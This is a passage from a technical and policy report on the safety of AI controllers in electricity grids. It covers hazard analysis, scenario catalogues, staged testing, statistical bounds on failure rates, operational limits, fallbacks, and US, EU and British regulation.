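STPA still depends on a complete diagram. In 2011, neither the California grid operator nor the western reliability coordinator knew about the separation scheme at San Onofre, so their engineers could not have included it in a diagram. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely an unsafe command is, and a real grid has so many commands that analysts have to choose which ones to examine most closely.

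### Catalogues of failure scenarios

Analysts can start from a catalogue of failure scenarios instead of thinking of every one themselves. NESCOR, a US cybersecurity programme that EPRI led, produced one for electric utilities in the 2010s. Its scenarios cover areas such as smart meters, demand response, electric vehicles and small generators. They include accidents as well as attacks, and each describes the weaknesses involved, the likely effects and possible remedies.

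Such a catalogue is quick to use and records what other companies have learned. The battery company could take a scenario about false demand-response messages and check whether its chargers would act on one. But NESCOR wrote its scenarios before utilities had today's AI systems, so they barely cover problems such as distribution shift.

The Idaho white paper contains a newer catalogue, in which Stewart and colleagues combine 11 uses of AI with ten ways of attacking or corrupting a model to produce 110 short scenarios. In one, false readings from batteries and solar panels make the control software overload some equipment and underuse the rest. In another, which involves no attack, dispatchers repeatedly override an outage system, and it learns from their changes to give rural areas a lower priority.

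The white paper's catalogue needs checking before use. The scenarios listed under cybersecurity describe thermostats and demand response, so at least one row appears to be misplaced. Most scenarios also concern one system at a time, so an analyst could review all 110 and still miss the danger from two systems that are working properly but respond to the same price.

### Europe's AI4REALNET use cases

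AI4REALNET is a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. One of its grid use cases describes an assistant that helps operators relieve overloaded lines. Another covers moving an assistant from the simulator where it was trained to a real control room.

These use cases are more detailed than an entry in the Idaho catalogue. They describe how an operator and an assistant work together and how researchers could judge the result. This can reveal problems that a single rating would hide. For example, an assistant may recommend a good remedy but leave the operator too little time to check it, or it may perform well only while the grid behaves like the simulator.

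AI4REALNET mainly aims to design and evaluate useful assistants, while the Idaho method helps a utility decide how much caution a use needs. The European grid cases also focus on the control room, so they would be of limited help to the battery company, whose program acts on thousands of homes without an operator approving each command.

A utility could combine the methods by using the Idaho catalogue to choose which uses to study first, STPA to find unsafe commands, and failure scenarios to check for omissions. For a control-room assistant, it could then describe the operator's work in as much detail as AI4REALNET does.

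### What must an analysis of cascades add?

An analysis of cascades has to include systems that the company doesn't own. The battery company should find out who else uses its price forecast, AI model, cloud service or device supplier, and add up how much power could change if all these systems failed together. Suppose a second company in the city has 10,000 chargers and buys the same forecast. The data error at 18:00 then adds 240 MW instead of 170 MW, and the lines carry 960 MW. Neither company could calculate that from its own records, so the grid operator would have to collect the information from both.

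The analysis also has to compare how fast the AI acts with how fast anyone could notice and respond. The Idaho method covers software that is too slow, but acting too fast can also be dangerous. The battery program removes the city's N-1 security within a few seconds. If the grid operator runs its contingency analysis every five minutes, the danger could go unnoticed for almost that long. The operator would then need more time to telephone the company and get the command reversed.

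The team must also check N-1 security, as well as overloads, after the AI's worst plausible command. The 170 MW increase is safe when the lines carry 600 MW but unsafe when they carry 720 MW, so the team should test it for the most heavily loaded day on which the program could run. If one mistake can switch the entire fleet, planners should treat that as a single event, as they do the loss of a large power station.

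Finally, the team has to trace how other automatic devices would respond. The extra load may trigger a relay meant to detect distant faults, which would trip a line before it overheats. Voltage controls may restore demand that had fallen. Batteries can make emergency load shedding less effective. If a neighbourhood uses 20 MW while its home batteries supply 15 MW, disconnecting it relieves the grid of only 5 MW. A planner who knew only the neighbourhood's consumption would have expected 20 MW.

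## What tests, limits and rules keep grid AI from causing a cascade?

Use-case analysis showed that the battery company's program could make the city insecure by switching on every device when the lines already carry more than 630 MW. The company can give the program live readings from the three lines and a rule to keep their total below 800 MW. It then has to test the new version, first in simulation and then in increasingly close contact with the real grid. Tests can't rule out rare failures, so engineers also set fixed limits on the program. Few binding rules require any of this specifically for AI.

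### From simulation to live operation

In simulation, engineers can replay past evenings and feed the program false prices and faulty readings. Suppose the line readings freeze at 600 MW while the true load is 720 MW. The program calculates that adding 170 MW will keep the load below its 800 MW limit, so it switches on every device and takes the load to 890 MW. Even with the correct limit, the program needs a rule to stop adding demand when its readings are out of date.

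The next stage, hardware-in-the-loop testing, connects real relays and controllers to a computer that simulates the grid in real time. Amplifiers turn the calculated voltages and currents into electrical signals for this equipment. If a relay trips, its signal goes back to the computer, which disconnects the corresponding line in the simulated grid.

Testing with real chargers can reveal delays that the first simulation left out. For example, the order to stop charging might pass through a manufacturer's server and take 40 seconds to arrive, while the overloaded lines trip after 30. However, a laboratory has room for perhaps a few dozen chargers, so it can't show how 10,000 of them would behave on home internet connections.

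Engineers can then connect the program to live data without letting it control the grid, an arrangement often called shadow mode. The program records the commands it would have sent, and engineers compare them with what happened. This exposes the program to data faults and unusual days that nobody thought to simulate.

But commands in shadow mode have no effect on the grid. If the program issues a command at 18:00 to add 170 MW, the lines still carry 720 MW a minute later, and the command doesn't affect the price of electricity. Shadow mode therefore can't show price swings that the batteries would cause. Engineers have to feed the recorded commands into a simulator to estimate their effect.

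Finally, the company extends the program's authority in steps. The program might start by making recommendations, then act with an operator's approval, then act alone on 500 batteries and 500 chargers. The worst mistake with that many devices adds 8.5 MW. With 5,000 of each it adds 85 MW, enough to take the city from 720 MW past its secure total. Error-free operation with the small fleet is only weak evidence that the larger one would be safe, so each step needs its own simulation. The company should also decide in advance which errors would lead it to withdraw that authority, and send every new version of the model back to the first stage.

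Utilities have some reason to avoid live trials. A NERC white paper on field-testing new technology points out that utilities must keep the grid secure and manage a substantial risk of penalties for breaking NERC's standards. In Britain, Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) describes a proposed "technical sandbox", where companies could test AI under Ofgem's oversight before using it on the live system.

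### How many successful tests are enough?

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction *p* of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* in a row succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. With any higher failure rate, a perfect record would have been even less likely. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*pn*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is approximately

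3/*n*

| Independent trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If one trial fails, engineers need about 47,000 trials in total to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Even that rate may be too high, because a controller that acts 20 times a day would make a mistake about once every 500 days. A grid with N-1 security should survive most of those mistakes, but it might not survive one during a storm.

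A fast simulator might run 30,000 trials overnight. Live trials take far longer because the conditions that matter are rare. If the city's lines come close to their secure total on 20 evenings a year, observing 30,000 such evenings would take 1,500 years.

Simulated trials are often not independent, though. Suppose engineers create 30,000 scenarios by making small changes to 20 recorded evenings. A controller that copes with one version of an evening will probably cope with the other 1,499. The trials then provide closer to 20 trials' worth of evidence than 30,000. Twenty successful trials only show that the failure rate is below about 14 per cent.

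The trials also have to represent real operation. Suppose a controller always fails when two particular lines are out of service, which happens in 1 trial in 100,000. A set of 30,000 random trials has a 74 per cent chance of never including that case. The controller's overall failure rate may well be below 1 in 10,000, as the test indicates, but the controller will still fail if a storm brings down those two lines.

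Engineers can deal with part of this problem by testing rare states on purpose. Suppose the grid spends one hour in 100 with a major line out. If 3,000 independent trials in that state produce no failures, the bound for that state is 1 in 1,000, and the state adds at most 1 in 100,000 to the overall failure rate. But this works only for states that engineers think to include, and before 2025 European engineers could easily have left out an overvoltage cascade.

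Ofgem goes further and lists "cannot be fully tested" among the characteristics of AI. That is too strong for some small models, because Venzke and colleagues proved the worst error their neural networks could make anywhere in a fixed range of demand. But their proof doesn't cover conditions outside that range or wrong measurements. Ofgem concludes that much of a system's reliability will have to come from the equipment and people around the AI, and that holds even for a model with a proven worst-case error.

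### Limits around the AI

The simplest limit is a cap on how much the AI may change at once. A separate fixed-rule program could stop the battery fleet from adding more than 80 MW, which would keep the city secure at 720 MW whatever price the AI received. The same cap would be too loose at 790 MW, and needlessly tight on a windy night when the lines carry 500 MW and the whole 170 MW fleet could charge safely. A cap that adjusts to the line readings wastes less capacity, but it depends on the readings being right.

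A limit on the speed of change gives people time to notice a mistake. If the fleet can add only 5 MW a minute, the load takes 16 minutes to rise from 720 to 800 MW, long enough for a contingency analysis that runs every five minutes to detect the danger. But the limit also slows the response when speed would help. Reversing the full 170 MW at that rate would take 34 minutes, far too long after a line has failed, so the company would want a slow limit on adding demand and a much faster one on removing it. Removing demand quickly isn't right for every cascade, because a sudden drop in demand would have made matters worse in Spain.

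Protection relays should stay independent of the AI, with their own measurements and with settings the AI can't change, so that they can protect equipment from a bad command. They don't protect the grid's safety margin, though, because a grid can lose its N-1 security (the ability to withstand the loss of any single component) without any line exceeding its rating. A drawback of keeping AI away from relays is that a trained model might find settings that avoid needless trips like those of 2003.

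A second model can catch some mistakes. Ofgem suggests monitoring AI with different AI components, a simulated copy of the system or conventional software. Suppose two models each make a wrong decision 1 time in 100, and the company acts only when they agree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1 time in 10,000. But if they share a price forecast that misleads them both 1 time in 200, they will both be wrong at least 50 times as often as that. The company also has to pay for two models and decide what to do when they disagree, which would happen in about 2 per cent of decisions if their errors are independent.

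A manual override lets an operator stop the AI. It works against slow mistakes, such as a fleet that charges for an hour when it shouldn't, but is of little use once lines are tripping every few seconds. The stop command also needs its own route to the equipment, because if it passes through the same server as the AI's commands, a server failure disables both. Ofgem recommends training operators to recognise malfunctions and intervene, and warns that both overconfidence in AI and distrust of it can undermine human oversight.

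### What if the fallback fails?

When the AI fails or an operator switches it off, something else has to take over. Stewart and colleagues suggest that high-consequence uses, such as autonomous protection, may need a fallback and manual control, while a program that writes customers' energy reports can run with less supervision.

The obvious objection is that a fallback nobody uses may be broken when it's needed. Suppose hidden faults appear in it at random, about once every ten years on average, and remain until a test finds them. If λ is the rate at which faults appear and *T* is the time between tests, the chance that the fallback is broken at any given moment is approximately

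λ*T*/2

With yearly tests, the chance that the fallback does not work when it is needed is about 5 per cent, and monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4 per cent. If nobody tests the fallback for ten years, there is a 63 per cent chance that it no longer works by the end.

The objection is therefore a good reason to test fallbacks often, not to do without them. Tests also have to reproduce the kind of failure the fallback is meant to handle. In 2003, FirstEnergy's backup server took over an alarm program that had already stalled. A test that only switched off a healthy main server would have missed this problem.

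A fallback can also become unsafe as the grid changes. Stopping all the batteries may be safe when the company first chooses it as the fallback, but not after demand has grown and planners rely on the batteries to keep the lines within their secure total. A test that only checks whether the batteries stop on command would miss this problem.

Testing a fallback also disturbs a working grid, so operators prefer to do it on quiet days, when a successful test reveals least about how the fallback would perform under strain. Running on the fallback routinely, say for one week in every month, would partly solve this. Operators would stay in practice and planners would learn whether the city can still manage without the AI, but the company would lose the AI's savings for about a quarter of the time.

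### What does the EU AI Act require?

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is used as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. A safety component either performs a safety function or could endanger people or property if it failed. A trained controller that sheds load to stop an overload would probably qualify, but a price forecast probably wouldn't, even though a wrong forecast could indirectly leave the three-line city without N-1 security.

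Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks throughout a system's life, use suitable training data and build the system to log events automatically. They will also have to make it accurate, robust and secure, and design it so that people can oversee it. Companies that use the system will have to assign competent people to oversee it.

Those duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone grid safety components and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until someone significantly changes their design. A grid controller that entered service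 in November 2027 could therefore run for years without having to meet the duties.

### Where are NERC's standards silent?

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory in the United States but contain no requirements specific to AI. Stewart and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI was not widely regulated in the electricity sector, and that standards would not keep pace with its adoption.

The standards still apply to some jobs that AI might take over. One standard requires grid operators to have a monitor that warns them if their alarm program fails. FirstEnergy had no such monitor in 2003. If an AI system became the alarm program, the monitor should detect a stall, but it might not detect that the AI was still running and had left out an important alarm.

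NERC's definitions leave other gaps. Its Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) cybersecurity standards focus on computer systems whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A model that forecasts tomorrow's demand would usually fall outside that definition, even if planners rely on it to decide which power stations to run.

NERC also requires a review before a company puts a new remedial action scheme into service, which addresses part of what went wrong at San Onofre in 2011. But NERC defines these schemes as detecting "predetermined" conditions. A trained controller can respond to conditions nobody listed in advance, so it is unclear whether the definition would cover it.

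NERC's standards mostly don't cover home batteries and chargers, because NERC regulates the high-voltage grid. NERC is considering new cybersecurity standards for systems that run in the cloud or belong to outside suppliers. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes this "100-series" as a more flexible alternative to the existing rules. The new standards would matter for AI because many utilities, especially small ones, buy their software from outside suppliers.

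### Britain, New York and Connecticut

Ofgem published the second version of its AI guidance in May 2026. The guidance describes good practice and isn't binding, but energy companies must still obey their licences. Ofgem considers the existing rules adequate for AI. It prefers to specify outcomes because detailed rules would have to cover every eventuality in a fast-changing technology. Companies can therefore choose suitable safeguards, but each must also judge how much testing is enough.

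The guidance warns that AI controlling physical equipment could cause inappropriate shutdowns with a cascading effect, and recommends "guardrails" to keep the system in a safe state. Its advice on trading concentrates on competition and market abuse and doesn't discuss many batteries responding to the same forecast. Ofgem's *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector* proposes further guidance on how companies can show that their AI is safe to use, but this would also be good practice rather than a requirement.

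New York's binding order of September 2026 requires disclosure but doesn't limit what AI may do. Utilities must report on their AI twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), and the first reports were due in mid-November. They must also disclose their policies, which the commission will judge against commonly accepted AI governance frameworks, Utility Dive reports. The regulators, whose concerns include configuration errors and "functional brittleness", plan to use the reports to decide what further regulation they need. The order covers utilities, so an independent company that controls home batteries may not have to report anything.

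In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked their state's regulator for a similar review. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that they want details of each system, how much human oversight it has and which outside suppliers it relies on. The list of suppliers could be particularly useful because it might show that several utilities depend on the same model or forecast.

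### Voluntary frameworks

The Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E) came out in April 2026. It contains 111 controls in 11 domains, according to its author's website, *AI Governance · OT/ICS Security · Critical Infrastructure*. It covers AI on the high-voltage grid and maps its controls to NERC's cybersecurity standards and four other frameworks. Those five deal with cybersecurity or AI management, and none explains how to calculate whether a grid would survive the loss of a line, so a utility would still need separate grid studies. The framework has no legal force of its own.

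EPRI is developing SAFERai.power, a set of tools meant to help utilities evaluate AI before they deploy it. EPRI argues that without a shared framework, every company has to invent its own.

More frameworks won't necessarily improve enforcement. *Lifecycle-Integrated Security for AI-Cloud Convergence in Cyber-Physical Infrastructure* (2026) argues that standards for AI, cloud computing and industrial controls already overlap, but nobody enforces them together. Its case study combines several of them in a scenario where a transmission operator's defences defeat an attack on both the physical grid and its finances. The scenario doesn't show how well a real company would carry out the same measures.

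### Which rules cover many systems acting together?

| Measure | Is it binding? | Does it cover many systems acting together? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, but not before December 2027 | Mostly no, because the duties apply to each system separately |
| NERC standards | Yes, for companies on the high-voltage grid | Partly, through studies of the whole grid, but they set no limits for fleets of home devices |
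| Ofgem's AI guidance | No | Slightly, by asking companies to consider effects on the broader system |
| New York's order | Yes, as a duty to report | It could reveal shared systems but doesn't limit them |
| Britain's random delay for car chargers | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, by spreading out their responses |

The rule that deals most directly with many devices acting together requires British electric car chargers to wait a random time before responding to a signal, whether it comes from a timer, a person or a trained model. The rule doesn't mention AI, which shows that rules about equipment can cover AI without a regulator having to decide what counts as AI. The delay slows a jump in demand but doesn't limit its size.

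Limits on individual companies don't solve that problem either. When the three-line city draws 720 MW, it can safely draw another 80 MW. If two battery companies each have a cap of 80 MW, both can obey it and still take the city to 880 MW. The grid operator would have to divide the 80 MW between them and adjust their shares as the load on the lines changed.
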